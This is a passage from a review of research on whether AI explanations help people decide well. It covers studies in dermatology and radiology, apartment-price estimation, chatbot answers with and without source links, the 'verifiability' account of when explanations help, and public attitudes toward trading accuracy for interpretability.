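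Two studies of a system for diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer, had different results on whether explanations make doctors more accurate. The system named the features it had found, such as an irregular pattern of pigment, and outlined them on the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first without AI, then with the AI's diagnoses, and then with its explanations too. The explanations raised their confidence and their trust in the system but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), the explanations improved the accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points, and experienced dermatologists gained about as much as others. Another skin study, reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits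 and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), found that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

Written explanations from language models have also helped radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A list of several possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, helped less than the reasoning. The list also made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. The explanations could be useful even if they didn't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, because a radiologist can compare each step with the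 scan.

### Apartment prices and chatbot answers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied either two or eight features, such as floor area, by fixed weights and added the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price.

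People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict for a new apartment, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. Seeing the weights also made them worse at spotting the model's large mistakes. The model badly overpriced some unusual apartments, such as those with far more bathrooms than their size would suggest, and participants who saw only the price corrected this more than those who saw the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since people who are busy with the weights may not notice that the apartment is odd.

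This suggests that a readable model does not automatically protect its users. But the participants were not property experts, and they saw one prediction at a time, unlike the pneumonia researchers who found the asthma rule.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. They created Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that they could control whether each answer was right, whether it included supporting details, and whether it linked to sources.

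| Added to the answer | Effect when the answer was right | Effect when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting details | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Links to sources | People relied on it more, but less than with details | People relied on it less |
| Details that contradict each other | – | People relied on it less |

An answer might contradict itself by saying that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics twice and then listing 1900, 1924 and 2024. The evidence on such contradictions is weaker than the rest, because they occurred by chance in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also found that both details and links made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is a drawback if the answer is wrong and a second question would have revealed the error.

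The result for links gives some support to the European Commission's advice that chatbots should name their sources on elections. But participants in an experiment are asked to find the right answer, so they probably check more than they would at home. The audits of cited sources also showed that real links often lead to pages that don't support the answer.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

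*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to verify, which would explain why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. On this account, how faithfully the explanation describes the model matters much less for a single decision.

In one example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Even an AI that solves only 10% of problems can then help a person who solves 80% alone. If she recognises every correct answer and solves 80% of the rest herself, she will get 10% + 80% × 90%, or 82%.

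The check may be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If the path in the explanation crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there could still be another way through. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, the user needs the paths to all three.

Most explanations in the research literature describe how the model reached its answer, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the explanation doesn't alert the user to the error. It can also be right for a bad reason. A user who notices this may reject the correct answer, or else has to solve the problem from scratch.

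Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 published results. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanation didn't allow people to verify the answer, and people with AI didn't do better than both. In the remaining three, people with AI did do better than both, but showing the AI's confidence without any explanation worked as well. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes a good fit easier to get.

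Many of the experiments above fit the account too:

| Task | What the explanation allowed people to check | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding on head CT scans | Whether there is blood at the marked spot | Better, mainly on difficult scans with a bleed |
| Lung lesions on X-rays | Whether there is a lesion at the marked spot | Fewer false alarms |
| Chatbot questions, with links | Whether the linked page gives the same answer | Less overreliance |
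| Brain tumour grades | Where the model looked, but not the grade | No clear effect |
| Sepsis doses | Which factors mattered, but not the right dose | No clear effect |
| Apartment prices | The model's calculation, but not the price | Large errors harder to spot |

The head CT result is also one-sided, like the maze result. A mark shows a reader where to look for a bleed, but a scan without marks doesn't help the reader find one that the AI missed. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists judging how far a cancer had spread could similarly use marked images to catch mistakes about particular lesions, but the marks didn't help them check how the AI had combined the lesions into an overall stage. The radiologists most trusted a different explanation, which resembled their own clinical reasoning.

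Some results fit this account less well. Prinster and colleagues' local explanations marked a spot that doctors could inspect, yet most doctors accepted the wrong advice. This may be because a shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge than blood on a CT scan. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors could have taken seconds to search the notes for the invented muscle test. The account covers what makes checking possible, but people also have to suspect that they need to check. Fluent advice from a system that is usually right gives them little reason to suspect this.

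Fok and Weld would expect explanations of a patient's risk score to do little to improve individual decisions, because nobody can verify a single patient's score. They accept that explanations can still help developers find faults and regulators audit a model.

### Warnings and second opinions

A warning may do more than an explanation to get doctors to check AI advice. Qazi's team tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic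 light showed doctors which answers to be careful with but did not explain ChatGPT's reasoning, and it will be less useful when all the models make the same mistake.

There is little evidence to support asking doctors to form their own view first. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 American doctors scored 82% when they gave their diagnosis before the AI did and 85% when the AI went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another trial, 48 doctors listened to heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

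The first of these trials also showed that an AI's second opinion can lose its value if the AI has already seen the doctor's diagnoses. Its answer included all three of the doctor's suggestions in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it had not. A doctor may therefore mistake a repetition of her own suggestions for confirmation.

### What doctors and patients ask for

Doctors tend to report that explanations increase their trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found a positive association in four of seven studies of medical imaging and little or no effect in two. In one study it covers, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* quotes a doctor who was comfortable with a psychiatric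 tool because its recommendations were never surprising. This is a doubtful reason to trust a tool, because one that never surprises a doctor can't correct her mistakes.

Developers may not offer the kind of explanation doctors want. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output and how it fitted into their work, and the information they found useful depended on their role. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Sixteen people are too few to represent a profession, but interviews like these can reveal needs that a questionnaire about heat maps would miss.

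Patients seem to want slightly different explanations than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a study that showed clinical scenarios to doctors and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as "the AI would have rated your risk as low if your blood pressure had been 20 points lower". The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit decisions.

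The review of imaging methods reports a similar result from 118 people without medical training, who each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those shown counterfactual images understood and trusted the explanations more, and were more satisfied with them, than those shown either of two kinds of heat map. But a counterfactual explanation shows how the model's prediction would change, not how the patient's health would. A patient might conclude that lowering her blood pressure would reduce her risk by the amount the model predicts, when the model has only learned a correlation.

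### Accuracy or an explanation

People who want explanations may still give them up for greater accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) put this choice to two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 members each. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts and discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a decision in criminal justice. For each use, they compared systems that ranged from fully explained but less accurate than a human expert to unexplained but more accurate.

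In the two medical cases, the jurors generally preferred accuracy. They considered what a wrong decision would do to a patient and how to make services more efficient. For jobs and criminal justice, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. An explanation could show a rejected applicant how to do better next time and help people find and correct bias in the system.

Thirty-six jurors are a small sample, but they had far more time and information than survey respondents do. Their choices also match Lazar's distinction between medical diagnoses and decisions by institutions that have power over people. But the jurors had to accept a fixed trade-off. They might have chosen differently if a good interpretable model had come within a point or two of the best opaque one, as often happens with tabular data.

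Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in seven studies with 2,475 people, published as *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants liked interpretable systems whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person, and however accurate it was. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy in those situations, they put accuracy first.

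Asking people only whether explanations matter would therefore give a misleading idea of what they would choose. Someone can sincerely rate an explanation of a cancer diagnosis as very important and still pick the system that misses fewer cancers. Neither study settles what a hospital should do, because people in the minority in a jury or survey are also patients, and some may need an explanation to decide about treatment.

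### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Users' own reports are a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them. The intensive-care doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. In the eye-tracking study, ratings didn't predict how long doctors looked at the explanations either. Kim and colleagues' participants thought answers with supporting details were better justified, but those details also made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

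Trust may also depend less on the quality of the reasoning than developers hope. In the 2023 melanoma study, researchers compared the features named by clinicians and by the AI on images where both reached the same diagnosis. Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when it had used the same features, but the correlation was only 0.087, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

An explanation that doesn't improve accuracy may still help a patient choose a treatment or help a rejected job applicant appeal. Most of these experiments measured only whether someone reached the right diagnosis or price, so they provide little evidence about those uses. Testing whether explanations help people challenge a wrong decision would require a different experiment, such as giving some applicants an explanation of a faulty rejection and counting how many find the fault.

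### From written cases to real patients

Most randomised studies of AI advice use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A doctor who reads a case can't examine the patient, order another test or see how a treatment works. She also has no other patients waiting, and her mistakes can't harm anyone. Because of these differences, overreliance on AI could be greater or smaller in a hospital than in these studies.

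The rate of planted errors matters too. The AI was wrong in 20% of cases in the head CT trial, and Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases they gave one group. A real product that was wrong this often would soon lose its users. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, it will lead doctors to make fewer mistakes in total, but they may also stop looking for its errors. An experiment with six or 50 cases is too small to test whether they do.

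Concentrating on wrong advice can also hide the opposite problem, that doctors ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* tested more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of task, including knee MRI scans and heart traces. They made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice. A hospital that responded to Jabbour and colleagues' results by teaching doctors to distrust AI might therefore lose more correct diagnoses than it saved.

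In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3, but this further drop was not significant. The average also hid differences between the sonographers, some of whom did worse with explanations than without. The study was too small to show who benefits, so a hospital would have to test the explanations on its own staff.

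*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real clinics that interviewed patients and prepared a report for the specialist they were about to see. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of specialists who had received these reports from the notes of those who had not, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The specialists therefore do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors in the reports, so the trial can't show whether a specialist would have caught a wrong one.
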